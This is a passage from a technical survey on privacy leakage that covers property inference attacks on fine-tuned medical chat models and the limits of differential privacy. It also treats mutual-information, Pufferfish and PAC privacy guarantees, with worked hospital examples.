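The other attack uses word frequencies to estimate the share of women in the training data. It assumes that the attacker knows which base model the victim started from, how the victim fine-tuned it and on how many conversations, and has about 15,000 similar conversations. The attacker trains five or six shadow models at each of seven shares of women, from 20% to 80%, and generates many texts with each model. An algorithm picks the words whose frequency best tracks the share, and a regression model is trained to estimate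 the share from those frequencies.

The table gives the average error in the estimated share of women, in percentage points. Always guessing 50% would give an average error of 13.3 points.

| Model | Chat-completion: sampling | Chat-completion: word counts | Question-and-answer: sampling | Question-and-answer: word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| Pythia | 3.8 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 13.1 |
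| Llama-3 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 14.5 | 8.8 |

In chat-completion mode, models clearly leak group statistics, and the leak is easy to exploit. For Llama-3, 500 generated texts were enough to bring the error below two percentage points. The shadow models in the word-count attack happened to include the true shares of 30%, 50% and 70%, which probably makes the attack look slightly more accurate than it is.

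In question-and-answer mode, sampling did worse than a constant guess. The model had never learned to write the patient's message, so the messages it generated reflected its original training, and the base models wrote as women 63% to 68% of the time. With Llama-1, the estimate was roughly in the high sixties regardless of the true share of women, so the error was 1.5 points when that share was 70% and 36.5 points when it was 30%.

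Word counts partly revealed the share of women in the training data. For Llama-1 in chat-completion mode, the most informative words were obvious ones such as "his", "her" and "female". For Llama-3 in question-and-answer mode, they included "cigarette", "quit" and "squats", which were all more frequent when the training data had fewer women, presumably because the doctors gave men that advice more often. This signal is fragile. When the attacker built the shadow models from Llama-3 but the victim had used Llama-1, the errors at the 30% and 70% shares rose from about 7 points to 20, the same as always guessing 50%.

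Diagnoses leaked in both modes, as one would expect if they appear on both sides of the conversation. The true share of digestive disorders was 12.7%, and estimates from sampling were off by 1.4 to 1.8 points in chat-completion mode and 1.8 to 3.9 points in question-and-answer mode. For mental disorders, the errors ranged from 0.6 to 2.6 points. This result is less impressive because the true share was only 5.1% and, for Pythia, the attack did no better than sampling from the model before fine-tuning.

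The estimates for childbirth were poor, with errors of 4.6 to 8.0 percentage points on a true share of 10.6%. Before fine-tuning, only 0.3% of the texts Llama-3 generated concerned childbirth. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training had led the models to avoid the subject.

*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, compares the attacks with a constant guess. On ChatDoctor, the pattern held for Llama-1. The attacks were off by about 3.5 points in chat-completion mode, while in question-and-answer mode sampling was off by 18 points and word counts by 10, compared with 13 for the constant guess. The paper also tests the attacks on a collection of medical calculation problems, where they had to infer whether 3%, 5% or 7% of the problems used a certain formula for kidney function. In chat-completion mode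 they were off by about 1 point, hardly better than the 1.3 points for always guessing 5%. So a fine-tuned language model may well reveal whether the patients in its training data were mostly women, but there is little reason yet to fear that it will reveal the exact frequency of something rare.

### Why differential privacy does not prevent it

In the earlier example of a hospital with 10,000 patients, an attacker might want to know whether the district's rate of diabetes is 10% or 12%. The hospital publishes a count with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1.

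If the district's rate is 10%, the expected count among the hospital's 10,000 patients is 1,000, and if it is 12%, the expected count is 1,200. The noise has scale 10 and a standard deviation of about 14. Sampling adds more variation, because the hospital's patients are only a sample of the district. Its standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30 at the lower rate and about 32 at the higher. The combined standard deviation is about 34. An attacker who answers "12%" whenever the published count is above 1,100 is using a threshold roughly three standard deviations from either expected count, and is wrong about twice in a thousand tries. With an exact count, the attacker would still be wrong a little less than once in a thousand.

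The noise therefore barely hinders this attacker, though it holds a membership attacker to 52.5%. For a group of records, ε is multiplied by the size of the group. Turning a dataset with 1,000 diabetics into one with 1,200 means changing 200 records, so at ε = 0.1 the guarantee for the group is 200 × 0.1 = 20. The probability of an output can then differ between the two datasets by a factor of up to e^20, or about 485 million.

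The hospital could choose ε to protect 200 records at once. Setting 200ε = 1 gives ε = 0.005, so the noise has scale 200 and a standard deviation of 283 patients, or 2.8 percentage points on the published share. A true rate of 12% could easily be published as 9% or 15%, which is not much use to a health authority deciding how many clinics to open. The attacker would still be right about 70% of the time. To hold the attacker to 52.5%, the hospital would need ε = 0.0005, and the standard deviation would be 28 percentage points.

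Having more patients would not reduce this error. A hospital with 100,000 patients has 2,000 more diabetics at 12% than at 10%, so it needs an ε ten times smaller than a hospital with 10,000. That adds ten times as much noise to a count ten times larger, so the error in the share is again 2.8 points. When the goal is to protect one person, the error shrinks as the dataset grows, because each person has less effect on the share. Hiding a gap between two shares requires an error of about the size of the gap at any dataset size, since anyone who can measure the share accurately can also tell the two cases apart.

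*Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (Chen and Ohrimenko, 2022) gives some experimental support for the group calculation. An attacker used released statistics to infer whether 45% or 55% of the records had an income-related property, and was right 75% of the time without protection. Of the mechanisms tested, noise calibrated to a whole group seemed to defend best, though the paper also proposes gentler ways to keep such a property secret.

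How much a trained model reveals about a group statistic has to be measured by experiment, because there is no simple way to calculate it. DP-SGD with ε = 1 gives 200 records a joint ε of 200, which rules out almost nothing. The model may still not reveal the statistic, because the actual leak can be much smaller than the guarantee allows, and the noise might happen to defeat the attack.

### Tests of private training

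Ateniese and colleagues tried differential privacy against their own attack and found that it did not work, but their attacker held some of the same records as the victim, which may explain the result. Suri and colleagues (2022) ran a cleaner test. They trained classifiers to predict income from US census data with DP-SGD, at ε = 1.0 and at ε = 0.12, and had the attacker distinguish training sets that were half women from sets with other shares. These are the averages:

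| Training of the victim's model | Income predictions right | Attack right, ordinary shadow models | Attack right, shadow models trained with the same ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 77.9% | 82.5% | (same) |
| ε = 1.0 | 77.0% | 69.3% | 86.4% |
| ε = 0.12 | 75.6% | 73.4% | 91.5% |

Private training lowered the model's accuracy by only one or two points and the attack's by 9 to 13, but the attack lost accuracy because noise had made the victim's models unlike the attacker's. Once the attacker trained shadow models in the same way, the attack was more accurate than it had been without differential privacy. The leak, measured in equivalent records, was about the same as before, at 2.9 records for ε = 1.0 and 4.8 for ε = 0.12, compared with 4.2 without differential privacy. An attacker could easily know the right settings, because organisations that use differential privacy often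 publish their epsilon, and good practice encourages them to.

These results cover one dataset and one property, and they vary a good deal with the share the attacker is testing for. Still, ε = 0.12 is a strong guarantee for machine learning, and it did not hide the share of women. Suri and colleagues tried several other defences that add noise to training and found that more accurate models generally leaked more. They suspect that noise reduces the leak mainly by stopping the model from learning the data well.

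*Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients in Machine Learning* (Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues, 2024) gives the attacker a closer view of training. Parties that train a model together often exchange gradients, which an attacker may be able to observe. In one test, the attacker saw gradients from batches of 16 people of the same sex, taken from the Adult data that Cormode had used, and had to infer which sex it was. The model predicted income and did not have sex among its inputs. This test is easier than the hospital's case because the attacker had to identify a property shared by everyone in the batch, not a proportion.

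The attack was scored on a scale from 0, for always guessing the more common sex, to 1, for always being right. Without protection it scored 0.94. DP-SGD with a little noise reduced the score to almost zero, at an ε of 96.9 for each training step, which gives practically no formal guarantee. Changing how the attacker compressed the gradients before analysing them raised the score back to 0.82. Reducing it to 0.06 then took 15 times as much noise, which corresponds to an ε of about 6.5 per step.

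Of the five defences compared, only DP-SGD stopped an attacker who knew about it, and the noise this took made the model less useful. The weak noise would have looked like a success if testing had stopped at the first attacker, so a failed attack is not strong evidence that a defence works.

They also found that larger batches made the attack easier. Averaging over more people obscures individual differences but preserves what the people have in common, so it helps hide each individual while making the group's statistics easier to infer. The attacker still did well in a harder test, which required identifying which of six ranges contained the share of women in a batch of 128 people.

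In federated learning, each participant trains on its own data and sends only model updates to a central server. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports experiments in which 5 to 30 participants trained a model to tell men from women in photographs. An attacker used the updates to try to detect whether a batch of another participant's photographs had a certain property related to race. The paper measured success as the probability that the attacker rates a batch with the property above one without it, so 0.5 is random guessing.

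With five participants, the attack scored 0.97. Protecting each photograph at ε = 10.7 reduced this to 0.95, and protecting each participant's whole collection at ε = 8.1 reduced it to 0.94. The model's accuracy fell from 90% to 83% and 85% respectively. These guarantees are weak, but a stronger one made the model nearly useless. At ε = 4.7 for each participant, its accuracy was between 51% and 59%, on a task where random guessing would give about 50%. With 25 or more participants, the attack was close to guessing even without protection, because each participant's contribution was such a small part of the total.

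Participant-level differential privacy should work here in principle. It treats everything a participant holds as a single record, so a fact about that participant's photographs becomes a fact about one record, which differential privacy is designed to hide. But it needs many participants to spread the noise over. A phone company can spread it over millions of handsets, while a group of hospitals training a model together may have only ten or twenty members.

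Neither of the papers on language models includes differentially private training in its main experiments. The best available guess, based on the census classifiers, is that using DP-SGD to fine-tune a model on patients' conversations would leave the share of women among the patients about as easy to infer as without it.

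## What does mutual information show about the limits of differential privacy?

Differential privacy limits how much an attacker who already has everyone else's record can learn from a release. The usual definition only compares neighbouring datasets, so this condition is easy to miss. Rewriting the definition with mutual information makes the condition explicit and shows that an attacker who starts with much less information can sometimes learn much more from the same release.

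Cuff and Yu did the rewriting. In their version, a mechanism is private at level t if

sup I(X_i;Y | X_−i) ≤ t nats,

where X_−i stands for all the records other than X_i, and the supremum, sup, is the largest value that the quantity can approach over all records and data distributions. Taking the largest value over all distributions makes the condition depend on the mechanism alone, as differential privacy does. Engineers define the capacity of a telephone line in the same way, as the most information it can carry whatever the caller sends. Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025), in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, treat every private mechanism as a channel of this kind, with data going in at one end and the release coming out at the other.

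Cuff and Yu prove that every ε-differentially private mechanism meets their definition, and that every mechanism that meets it is (ε, δ)-differentially private. Their definition is equivalent to (ε, δ)-differential privacy if either each record or the release can take only finitely many values.

### Why the theorem holds

Sarwate and colleagues define the privacy loss as the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probabilities under two neighbouring datasets. Under pure differential privacy, it lies between −ε and ε for every output. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two output distributions. For small ε, positive and negative losses largely cancel, so the average is at most about ε²/2, or 0.005 nats at ε = 0.1.

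Suppose an attacker has 9,999 of the hospital's 10,000 records. The attacker expects the output to follow a mixture of the distributions for each value the last record might have. These distributions all come from neighbouring datasets, and none can be further from the mixture than from the most distant of the others. The mutual information is the average divergence from the mixture, so it is also at most 0.005 nats.

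For the other half of the theorem, Cuff and Yu can pick the distribution, so they make the true dataset one of two neighbours with equal odds. The attacker then knows every record but one, and that record has two equally likely values. If some set of outputs were much more likely under one dataset than under the other, the attacker could use it to guess the unknown record. If the release conveys at most t nats about that record, the two probabilities can differ by at most √(2t), which is (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = √(2t).

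Converting a differential privacy guarantee to a mutual-information bound and back weakens it considerably. A mechanism with ε = 0.1 conveys at most 0.005 nats, but a bound of 0.005 nats guarantees only that δ is at most 0.1, a thousand times the 1/10,000 that the hospital should stay well below. Part of this loss is unavoidable because mutual information is an average, which a rare but serious disclosure barely changes. For example, a mechanism that publishes one patient's diagnosis outright with probability 0.7%, and otherwise publishes nothing, conveys at most 0.7% of one bit, or about 0.005 nats. The equivalence therefore means that driving one measure towards zero also drives the other towards zero, but it does not mean that equal values give equal protection.

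The condition about finitely many values matters for a similar reason. If a mechanism publishes a patient's file with probability δ, the average leak is δ times the information in the file. When δ is one in a million, the average leak is negligible for a yes-or-no diagnosis but one bit for a file of a million random bits. If records can be arbitrarily long, the average leak has no upper bound.

### The attacker who knows everyone else

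Cuff and Yu call the attacker who has all the other records the strong adversary. Ünsal and Önen note that the paper that introduced the Laplace mechanism had already described such an attacker, called the "informed adversary".

A guarantee against an attacker who knows every record but one may not protect against an attacker who knows less. In an example adapted from Cuff and Yu, a mechanism holds two patients' genomes. With a small probability p, it compares them and publishes the shared sequence if they are identical, or the word "different" if they are not. Otherwise it publishes nothing. An attacker who has one genome can learn only whether the other matches it, which is at most one bit, and only with probability p. If the patients are identical twins, an attacker who has neither genome obtains a complete one with probability p.

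Information theory gives a general limit on what such an outsider can learn:

I(X_i;Y) ≤ I(X_i;X_−i) + I(X_i;Y | X_−i).

The left side is what the release reveals about patient i to somebody who knows none of the records. The middle term is what the other patients' records reveal about patient i. Differential privacy controls the last term but has no effect on the middle one. If the records are independent, the middle term is zero, and the same limit applies to the outsider as to the strong adversary. If they are correlated, the middle term can be as large as the entropy of the secret.

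### Ten thousand people who share one bit

Suppose 10,000 people drank from the same well, and a parasite in the water infected either all of them or none, with equal odds. A clinic publishes the number infected with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, so the noise has scale 10. The published figure will be close to 0 or 10,000. A reader who guesses "infected" whenever it exceeds 5,000 has less than a 1 in 10²⁰⁰ chance of being wrong, and so learns a full bit about each person's infection status.

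Anyone who already has another drinker's record learns nothing new from the count, because the drinkers at this well are either all infected or all uninfected. For this distribution, the conditional information I(X_i;Y | X_−i) is therefore exactly zero, while I(X_i;Y) is practically one bit. The mechanism is still differentially private with ε = 0.1, because the guarantee compares the outputs for 10,000 and 9,999 infections, and a count of 9,999 never occurs at this well.

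Smaller groups can also lose substantial privacy. In the table below, all patients in a group have the same diagnosis, the attacker gives even odds on what it is, and the attacker already knows the data of everyone outside the group. The last column gives the noise scale needed to limit the attacker to the 52% that applies to a single independent patient.

| Patients who share the diagnosis | Attacker right, noise scale 10 | Noise scale needed for 52% |
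|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 10 |
| 4 | 59% | 40 |
| 10 | 70% | 100 |
| 50 | 96% | 500 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100,000 |

A family of four is therefore still fairly safe, but a village of 50 is not. The arithmetic is the same as for the group guarantee of kε for k records, except that the attacker here targets one person.

### No free lunch

In 2011 Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala built a general argument on such cases. They argued, roughly, that a useful release must let readers tell at least some datasets apart, such as one with 1,000 diabetics and one with 1,200. If these were the only two possible datasets, and Mr A had diabetes only in the second, the release would reveal whether he has diabetes. A similar example can be constructed for any useful mechanism, so no useful mechanism can be guaranteed to hide every personal fact without assumptions about the data distribution.

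Kifer and Machanavajjhala also defined free-lunch privacy, the condition that a guarantee without assumptions would require. It applies the factor e^ε to every pair of datasets, not only neighbours. Cuff and Yu express the corresponding condition as I(X;Y) ≤ ε for every distribution, so at ε = 0.1 a release could convey at most a seventh of a bit about the entire dataset. The hospital's count, which cannot exceed 10,000, would need noise of scale 100,000.

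*Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) draws the same distinction using a stricter measure. Pointwise maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which a particular output raises the probability of any value of the secret, so a rare but severe leak is not averaged away. Differential privacy limits this leakage about each record if the records are independent, and free-lunch privacy limits it whatever the distribution. The paper adds that the leakage can be noticeably smaller than ε when the dataset has high entropy.

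Kifer and Machanavajjhala also gave more ordinary cases than Mr A's contrived two-dataset world. In one, Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two become friends there. The link between Alice and Charlie is evidence that Bob took part, but it isn't in Bob's record or his list of friends. Kifer and Machanavajjhala concluded that protecting one record hides the evidence of a person's participation only if records are independent, and wrote in 2012 that "assumptionless privacy definitions are a myth".

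### Does differential privacy assume independent records?

Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal repeated the claim in a stronger form in *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, arguing that the guarantee implicitly assumes all records are independent. They support this with an attack on data from Gowalla, a location-sharing social network. Friends tend to visit the same places, and the attack used these social ties to infer a user's location from differentially private answers. Their remedy, dependent differential privacy, adds more noise the more strongly one person's record depends on another's. The data owner has to know how strong that dependence is, because underestimating it breaks the guarantee and overestimating it adds unnecessary noise. Their method also considers dependence only between pairs of people.

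Frank McSherry, who helped to introduce differential privacy in 2006, objected in the comments under their post. He wrote that the guarantee holds whether or not the records are independent. Differential privacy conceals the data that come from each individual, not all the data about each individual. Mittal had pointed out that removing one's own genome from a database may not help if a close relative's stays in. McSherry answered that whether one has the right to suppress the relative's contribution is an ethical question.

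McSherry also asked about the leak measured at ε = 0. Liu replied that it stays above zero for an attacker who knows how the records depend on one another, since the attacker learns something from that knowledge alone. But at ε = 0 the release does not depend on the data, so this part of the leak cannot come from the release. A measure that includes it can, like absolute risk, rate pure noise as dangerous.

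Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, trace the quarrel to a confusion between correlation and causation. In their example, Ada and her son Byron both consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. There are three different changes one could make or observe:

- If somebody alters the answer Ada gives, the probability of any result changes by a factor of at most e^ε. This is true however closely she and Byron are related.
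- If somebody could alter Ada's genes before Byron's birth, his answer might change as well, and the factor could be as large as e^(2ε).
- If somebody merely learns that Ada has the disease, the probability they assign to a result can shift through every relative and neighbour whose health goes with hers, and ε sets no limit on the shift.

Differential privacy limits the effect of changing one person's answer, which statisticians would call an effect size, and it requires no assumption about how the data arose. Limiting association, meaning what the release reveals about Ada by any route, does require such an assumption. Dwork described the promise in causal terms in 2006, writing that if a bad disclosure occurs, "it will not be the presence of her data that causes it".

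The guarantee can also be stated in terms of an attacker's beliefs. Tschantz and colleagues describe a result by Shiva Kasiviswanathan and Adam Smith, who compared what an attacker believes after seeing the release with what the same attacker would believe had one person withheld their data. Under differential privacy these beliefs are close, whatever the attacker knew beforehand. In the well example, the attacker is nearly certain in both cases.

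McSherry is right about the mathematics, and it is best not to say that differential privacy "assumes independence". But Mittal's practical complaint still holds. He observed that system designers apply differential privacy to social networks and genetic data without asking whether withholding one record would have kept the secret. It would not have done so for someone who drank from the well. Tschantz and colleagues accept that the associative reading suits the participants as a group, but they leave open whether this collective interest counts as privacy.

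### How much can a release reveal about the whole dataset?

A differential privacy guarantee for single records implies only a weak limit on I(X;Y), the information the output reveals about the whole dataset. With 10,000 records and an ε of 0.1 for each, the guarantee for all the records together has an ε of 1,000. Cuff and Yu derive from this an upper bound on I(X;Y) of nε, or 1,000 nats.

Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, give ceilings that also apply to Gaussian noise, for which no pure ε exists. Their definition limits the whole distribution of the privacy loss through a single number ρ (rho), and every ε-differentially private mechanism satisfies it with ρ = ε²/2. The information is then at most

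- ρn² nats for any data, which is 500,000 nats at ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000
- ρn nats for independent records, which is 50 nats.

The square comes from how contributions add up. If each person contributes a vector of fixed length and the mechanism publishes the sum with Gaussian noise, the information grows with the square of the sum's length. When everyone contributes the same vector, the sum is n times as long and its squared length is n² times as large. Independent vectors point in different directions and mostly cancel, so the squared length is only n times as large.

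The bound of 500,000 nats places no real limit on what the hospital's release can reveal, because 10,000 yes-or-no diagnoses contain at most 6,931 nats. Since the count has a pure ε, the bound of 1,000 nats applies instead, but that is still about a seventh of the maximum. If the records are independent, the bound is 50 nats, less than 1% of the maximum. These are upper bounds, not estimates, and the noisy diabetes count conveyed only about 1.7 nats. For very small datasets, the formula with the square gives the tighter bound, which limits usefulness as much as leakage. A release at ε = 0.1 from ten records can convey at most half a nat about them.

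These upper bounds on mutual information can disappear when δ is above zero. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011) proves that an (ε, δ) guarantee implies no effective limit on the information about the dataset, however small ε is and even if δ is exponentially small. A data owner who wants a firm limit on I(X;Y) has to impose it directly, as PAC privacy does.

### Pufferfish privacy: writing the assumptions down

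Kifer and Machanavajjhala's own answer to their argument was a framework called Pufferfish, which they published in 2012. The data owner has to specify three things:

- the secrets, for example "patient 17 has diabetes" and "patient 17 does not have diabetes"
- the pairs of secrets that an attacker must not be able to tell apart
- the probability distributions that the data might plausibly come from.

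A mechanism M satisfies the definition if, for each of these distributions, each pair of secrets R and T, and each set A of possible releases,

Pr[M(X) ∈ A | R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X) ∈ A | T] + δ.

The formula looks like differential privacy, but the probabilities cover the randomness in the data as well as the noise. Learning that patient 17 has diabetes also changes the probability that patient 17's brother has it, and the definition accounts for this.

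Suppose patient 17's brother has a 30% risk of diabetes if patient 17 has it and a 12% risk otherwise, and the other patients' diagnoses are independent of theirs. To hide patient 17's diagnosis at ε = 0.1, the hospital's count needs noise of scale 12, compared with 10 if the brothers' diagnoses were independent and 20 if they always agreed. Treating the two brothers as one record would also protect them, but would require a scale of 20. The required scale depends heavily on which distributions the owner includes. Adding the one in which all 10,000 patients share a diagnosis raises it to 100,000, the free-lunch level.

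Differential privacy is a special case of Pufferfish privacy and can be obtained from it in two ways. Nuradha and Goldfeld (2022), in *Pufferfish Privacy*, take entire datasets as the secrets and neighbouring datasets as the pairs, and allow every distribution. Kifer and Machanavajjhala took facts about one person's record as the secrets and allowed only distributions with independent records, which led them to claim that differential privacy assumes independence. Both descriptions give the same guarantee, so whether differential privacy "assumes" independence depends on which description is used.

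A secret can be a fact about a group rather than a person. In Nuradha and Goldfeld's example, a company wants to publish the average salary in each of four departments while hiding whether more than a certain number of employees in each one got a raise. Last year's averages are already public. Differential privacy adapted to this case would make every department with many raises look like every department with few. Pufferfish only requires the two kinds of department to look alike on average, which takes less noise. This secret is close to a population property, and Pufferfish can also hide such properties.

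This flexibility has made the framework hard to use. *Privacy-preserving Analysis of Correlated Data* (2016), which studied social networks and records of one person's physical activity over time, identified the lack of suitable mechanisms as the main obstacle. The general method that followed, the Wasserstein mechanism, compares the distributions of the answer for every pair of secrets and scales the noise to the largest gap. This often takes too much computation to be practical. Pufferfish guarantees also do not always compose. Two releases that are each safe may be unsafe together, so a data owner cannot simply add up the ε values.

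Nuradha and Goldfeld therefore carried Cuff and Yu's idea over to Pufferfish. Their condition is

sup I(g(X);M(X) | w(X)) ≤ t,

where g(X) is the secret, w(X) is whatever the attacker already knows, and the supremum covers the secrets and distributions on the owner's list. If g(X) is one record and w(X) is all the others, and the list contains every distribution, this becomes Cuff and Yu's definition. The strong adversary is then one setting among many. A hospital worried about relatives could let w(X) be empty, and a company could set it to last year's salaries.

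As before, a Pufferfish guarantee at ε implies this condition with t equal to ε²/2 or ε, whichever is smaller. The proof of the converse, like Cuff and Yu's, needs every distribution to be available, so the theorem doesn't give the converse for a short list of plausible distributions. Composition improves somewhat. The total for several releases is the sum of their levels plus a term for how much the releases reveal about one another once the secret and the public information are fixed. That term is zero if the two together determine the whole dataset, as they do in differential privacy. With less public information, it can be positive, because two noisy answers about the same unknown records are correlated.

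The mutual-information form also has simple noise formulas, which use the spread of the answer given the public information instead of its sensitivity. This helps with quantities such as total hospital bills, where a single bill could be arbitrarily large but the typical spread is modest. But the formulas can add more noise than necessary. For a single number, Laplace noise of scale s/(e^t − 1) is enough to reach a level of t nats, where s is the standard deviation of the answer given w(X), averaged over what the attacker might know. One unknown diagnosis changes the diabetes count with a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the formula gives a scale of about 100 for a level of 0.005 nats. The ordinary Laplace mechanism reaches the same level with scale 10. The formula adds more noise because it limits all the information in the noisy answer, including information that isn't secret.

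### Attackers with limited knowledge

Pufferfish requires the data owner to list plausible distributions, which is hard for a real population. Several other definitions narrow the choice of distributions. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) lists membership privacy, Bayesian differential privacy and coupled-worlds privacy among the responses to correlated data. Bayesian differential privacy fixes one distribution but protects each record against attackers who know any subset of the others. In Cuff and Yu's notation, it limits I(X_i;Y | X_S) for every subset S of the other records. Noiseless privacy and distributional differential privacy are two earlier definitions that also model an attacker with partial knowledge. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a PhD thesis, finds that both have undesirable consequences when the data are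 correlated, and repairs one of them with a causal version.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Maximal Per-Record Leakage and Leakage-Distortion Functions*, measure leakage as a single number. They assume that the attacker has at least b bits of uncertainty about the whole dataset, so that H(X) ≥ b, and allow any correlation between records. The leakage is the largest mutual information I(X_i;Y) between a record X_i and the output Y, over all records and all such attackers. The measure does not condition on the other records, so it covers an outsider who does not know them, whom differential privacy leaves out. A companion 2026 paper by Wu and others showed that standard mechanisms, including randomised response and Gaussian noise, can meet a limit of this kind.

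The rule excludes the well example, where the attacker's total uncertainty is one bit, but it restricts only the amount of uncertainty, not how it is spread across patients. Suppose 101 of the hospital's patients share one diagnosis, all or none with equal odds, and the other 9,899 diagnoses are independent coin flips. The attacker then has 9,900 bits of uncertainty out of a possible 10,000, yet the noisy count at ε = 0.1 lets the attacker guess the shared diagnosis correctly about 84% of the time. This is a leak of roughly 0.25 nats about each of the 101 patients, 50 times the 0.005 nats that the strong adversary can gain. For this count, b would have to be extremely close to its maximum to keep the leak small, and it is not obvious how an owner could know that an attacker's uncertainty is that high.

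Wu and colleagues developed algorithms that compute a mechanism's leak and search for the mechanism that leaks least at a given accuracy. In tests on simple binary channels and sums, they found mechanisms that were more accurate than standard differentially private ones for the same leak. The tests were very small, and one of the trade-off curves is for only two records with b = 0, a setting that excludes no attacker. The algorithms' computing time grows exponentially with the number of records.

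## How does a privacy guarantee based on mutual information work?

The guarantee limits I(X;Y), the information that a release carries about the whole dataset, and converts that limit into a maximum success rate for attackers. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2023) introduced the best-developed version. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from machine learning theory for what a learner can achieve, which PAC privacy applies to what an attacker cannot achieve.

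Unlike differential privacy, PAC privacy holds only for data from a distribution that the owner specifies. In return, the owner can find the right amount of noise by running the mechanism many times, without proving how much one record can change its output.

### The inference game

Xiao and Devadas define the guarantee through a game between the data owner, here the hospital, and an attacker.

1. The hospital draws a dataset X from a distribution D.
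2. It runs the mechanism M and hands over the release M(X). The attacker knows D and M and has unlimited computing power.
3. The attacker returns a guess about X, and a test fixed in advance decides whether the guess counts as a success.

The test can require almost anything of the attacker, such as recovering one patient's record exactly, estimating a patient's blood pressure to within five points, or saying whether Mr A is in the dataset. The mechanism is PAC private at a given level if no attacker can pass the test with more than a stated probability.

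That success rate doesn't show how much a release reveals, because an attacker can sometimes do well without the release. If 12% of patients have diabetes, someone who guesses "no diabetes" for every patient is right 88% of the time. Xiao and Devadas therefore compute the best success rate possible for someone who knows only D, and limit how much a release can raise it.

### From information to a success rate

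Let q be the attacker's best success rate before the release and p the rate afterwards. The main theorem is

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I(X;M(X)).

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no outcomes with probabilities p and q. It is zero when p equals q and grows as p rises above q.

The proof uses the fact that no computation on a release can add information about the data. It compares two attackers. One guesses from the real release, and the other guesses from a release that the hospital computed from an unrelated dataset, so it succeeds with probability at most q. The two situations differ only in whether the release was computed from the data the attacker is guessing about, and mutual information is the divergence between them. If we look only at whether each attacker succeeds, that divergence can shrink but not grow.

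The right side of the theorem does not depend on the test, so one limit on mutual information restrains every attack at once. Only q has to be worked out separately for each attack. A simpler but looser bound follows from the theorem:

p − q ≤ √(I(X;M(X))/2).

Suppose a record has 100 equally likely values, so that q is 1%, and the release conveys 1 nat. The theorem then caps the attacker's success at 36%, while the simpler bound gives 72%. The theorem gives these caps for two starting points:

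| Information in the release | Cap if q = 1% | Cap if q = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 36% | 100% |
| 0.1 nats | 8% | 72% |
| 0.01 nats | 2.7% | 57% |

A one-nat bound on mutual information meaningfully limits an attacker who starts with a 1% chance of guessing correctly. It does not limit one who starts at 50%, because answering a yes-or-no question with even odds takes only 0.69 nats. Membership inference usually starts at 50%, so a one-nat bound does not limit it in the usual case.

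The limit on an attacker's chance of success is lower when the attacker wants one record out of many and the mechanism treats them all alike. Xiao and Devadas show that if ten independent records each have 100 possible values, and the release conveys 1 nat of information about all of them together, the chance of guessing a given record correctly is at most 17%. With 50 records, it is at most 6%.

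### Finding the noise

I(X;M(X)) can be large even when the output is an average over many people. Suppose the hospital publishes the exact average weight of a random half of its patients. If every possible half has a slightly different average, someone with a list of all the patients' weights could in principle work out exactly who was drawn. A larger pool makes this leak larger, because there are more possible halves to tell apart.

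Mutual information is also very hard to compute for a complicated mechanism. Xiao and Devadas get round this by adding Gaussian noise B, which gives a bound that depends only on how the outputs vary:

I(X;M(X) + B) ≤ ½ · ln det(I + Σ_M · Σ_B⁻¹).

Here Σ_M is the covariance matrix of the outputs. Its entries describe how much each released number varies from one dataset to another and how the numbers vary together. Σ_B is the covariance matrix of the noise, I on the right is the identity matrix, and det is the determinant. For a single released number, the bound is ½ · ln(1 + output variance/noise variance). To keep the information below a budget of b nats, it is enough to set the noise variance to the output variance divided by 2b.

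The hospital could apply this to its diabetes count. It includes each of its 10,000 patients in a sample with probability ½, counts the diabetics in the sample, adds noise and doubles the result. If 1,200 patients have diabetes, the sample count has a standard deviation of about 17. At a budget of 1/128 nats, the hospital must add noise with a standard deviation of about 139. The published figure then has a standard deviation of about 280 around the true count.

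For a release with many numbers, the algorithm works like this:

1. Draw many datasets from D, run the mechanism on each one and record the outputs.
2. Estimate the covariance matrix of the outputs.
3. Find the independent directions in which the outputs vary, and the variance λ along each.
4. Add Gaussian noise whose variance along direction i is √λᵢ · (√λ₁ + √λ₂ + …)/2b.

Directions in which the output hardly varies therefore get hardly any noise. The usual Gaussian mechanism for differential privacy adds the same amount in every direction, so the total grows with the number of values released even if most of them never change. If a model has a million parameters but retraining it on other samples moves them mainly along ten directions, PAC privacy needs roughly the amount of noise required for ten directions.

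The hospital can run the mechanism only a finite number of times, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level, which rises with more runs. The algorithm adds a small safety margin to the noise, and it goes back to equal noise in all directions when it cannot reliably distinguish them. For training procedures that are themselves random, Xiao and Devadas give a different algorithm that compares the outputs from pairs of datasets. It needs fewer runs but usually adds more noise.

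Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025) prove in *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* that the log-determinant bound is exact only when the noisy output follows a bell curve. Otherwise the bound is too high, and the owner adds more noise than the budget requires. Suppose a mechanism outputs 0 or 1 with equal odds, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The bound gives 1.6 nats, although the output contains only 0.69 nats before noise is added. With a standard deviation of 5, the bound and the true value are both about 0.005 nats, so the excess noise matters mostly when budgets are loose.

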